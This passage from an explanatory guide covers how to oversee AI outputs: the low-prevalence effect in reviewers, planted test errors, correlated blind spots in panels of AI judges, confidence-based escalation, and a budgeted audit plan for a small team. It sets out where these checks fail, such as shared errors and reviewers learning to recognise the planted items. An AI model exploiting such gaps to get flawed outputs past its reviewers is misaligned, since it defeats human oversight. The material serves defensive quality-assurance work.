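Reviewers who rarely meet an error may stop expecting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people missed a larger share of the targets, and decided faster that nothing was there, when only 2% of images contained a target than when half did. Reviewers may respond the same way to expected AI outputs, and the problem would get worse as AI systems improve and make fewer errors.

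Many airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats more frequent, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with students looking for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, the students searched for a T or an O, each present in 10% of the displays. The researchers then added 50 displays with known targets to every 150 ordinary ones, and 80% of the added displays contained the same letter.

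| Letter | Found without planted displays | Found with them |
|---|---|---|
| In 80% of planted displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| In 20% of planted displays | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The improvement for the less common letter could be due to chance. In another experiment, there was no improvement for a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking suggested that students looked first at shapes resembling the commonly planted letter but did not inspect more of the display.

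The planted errors therefore have to resemble the real ones. Planting only wildly implausible figures might make reviewers better at noticing what they already notice. A mix of omissions, small errors in the hoped-for direction and popular misconceptions would be better, all in outputs that look expected. Feedback was not essential in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but they recommend it because it ensures that people see the errors they missed.

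False alarms were very rare with these simple letters. Reviewing a report or a program is harder, so planted errors might also make reviewers reject more good outputs, and a manager should count those rejections. Becker and colleagues list several measures that failed to solve the problem of rare targets, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which areas they had not looked at.

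### Adding reviewers who make different mistakes

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses, and AI judges often miss the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

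Judges from different model families help somewhat more. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to validate labels for online shopping. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula given earlier for a panel of AI judges, adding a second judge from the same family raises the number of effective votes from 1 to 1.3, while adding one from another family raises it to 1.5. All 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. The panel still did better than any single judge, but it was much less useful than its size suggests. Hossain and colleagues also found that changing the model family, prompt or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

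Requiring unanimous approval doesn't solve this problem. Zhou had three judges from different families assess the persuasive wrong answers, and all three accepted 55% of them. People can share an AI system's errors too. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, notes that another expert who settles disagreements can correct the AI only when the human readers did not make the same mistake.

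Giving reviewers different evidence may help more than giving the same evidence to more reviewers. X-ray measurements, for example, exposed the error in Millikan's value. At the mail-order firm, a second analyst could compare the reported orders with the payments in the accounts. The missing telephone orders would show up as a difference between the totals, even if both analysts expected orders to fall.

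### Escalating only the uncertain cases

A team can also let an AI judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) gave this approach a statistical guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*. Their judges chose the better of two answers. Each judge repeated the comparison with examples of different people's preferences in its prompt, and its confidence was high when the results agreed.

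The researchers then used about 500 comparisons that people had already judged to set a confidence threshold. The guarantee applies to the cases above this threshold:

P(judge agrees with people, given that it decides) ≥ target.

The target might be 85%, and the method is designed to meet it for at least 90% of the calibration sets that a team might draw. If the first judge's confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the method gives no verdict.

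On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it decided every case. With a target of 85% agreement, a sequence of three judges decided 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. A simpler rule accepted GPT-4's decision whenever its stated probability was high enough. This rule decided 95.2% of cases but met the target in only 0.1% of trials.

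The guarantee covers only how often the judge agrees with people, so if they share a misconception, their agreement on a wrong answer counts as a success. The guarantee is also an average over all the cases the judge decides. If a judge decides 800 outputs with a target of 95%, up to 40 disagreements are acceptable, and all of them could be expected outputs that the judge wrongly passed. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of additional errors that people and the judge share.

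Jung and colleagues found that people also disagreed more often on the cases their method left undecided. The method is therefore useful for finding contentious cases, but not for finding confident errors that are shared. The threshold also depends on calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The guarantee still held when the new answers came from different models, but this doesn't show that it would hold for new kinds of mistake. Teams that use escalation should therefore keep auditing a random sample of the outputs the judge accepts.

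### A plan for a team of three

Suppose three people at the mail-order firm review 1,000 AI outputs a month, with the same error rates and costs as before. They could divide their checks as follows.

| Monthly checks | Number | Cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surprising outputs | 100 | $2,000 | Catches about 36 errors |
| Expected outputs chosen at random | 30 | $600 | Catches one or two errors and shows how common they are |
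| Planted errors in outputs that look expected | 10 | $200 | Shows how many errors the checks catch |

One person acts as coordinator each month. Before seeing the outputs, the coordinator writes down the likely answer to each question, which takes about four hours at 15 seconds each. The coordinator then uses these predictions to sort the outputs. A computer picks the random sample and shuffles all 140 outputs into one queue for the other two people. Checking the queue takes about 47 hours at 20 minutes per output. The coordinator removes the planted outputs afterwards.

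The checkers don't know why an output is in the queue. They work through a fixed list of checks for each type of output, at least one of which compares it with a separate source, such as the accounts. If the output is a single figure, the coordinator hides its true value by adding a secret offset until the checks are complete. Accepting and rejecting an output should take equal effort on the form, because annotators who had to type corrections let more errors pass.

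If the team adds an AI judge, the judge should work out its own answer before it sees the system's answer. For longer outputs, the judge should check each claim in a separate step. This worked better in Liu and Gao's tests than rewording the prompt.

The random and planted checks cost $800 a month and prevent about $405 of losses, so the net cost is $395 plus the coordinator's time. After three months, the team will have made 90 random checks. If 5% of expected outputs are wrong, the team should have found about four errors. Six errors would imply an error rate of 7.4%, the rate at which a full check of an expected output pays for itself.

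The team could treat six or more errors as an alarm. This rule would catch a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10% about 83% of the time, but would give a false alarm about 22% of the time if the rate were still 5%. After an alarm, the team should therefore double the random sample for a month and see which types of output contain the errors before deciding whether to check all 900. If the rate has doubled, checking them all would save a net $6,300 a month.

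The planted errors show whether the random checks are reliable. Over three months, the checkers should catch about 27 of the 30. If they catch 23 or fewer, their detection rate is probably below 90% and the estimated error rate is too low. Catching familiar types of planted error but missing new ones suggests that the checkers have learned to recognize the usual plants. If they spend 20 minutes on surprising outputs and five on expected ones, they are working out which outputs were expected and skipping steps on the list for those.

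The coordinator can also undermine the plan, for example by recording vague priors so that fewer outputs count as surprising. If surprising outputs fell from 100 a month to 40 and the questions hadn't changed, that would be a reason to check how the coordinator is sorting outputs.

A long run without errors also needs an explanation. If 5% of expected outputs are wrong, the chance of finding none in 90 checks is under 2%. The AI system may have improved, or the checkers may share its mistakes. Customer complaints about outputs that passed a full check would suggest shared mistakes. The team should then have someone from outside repeat some of the checks using different data.
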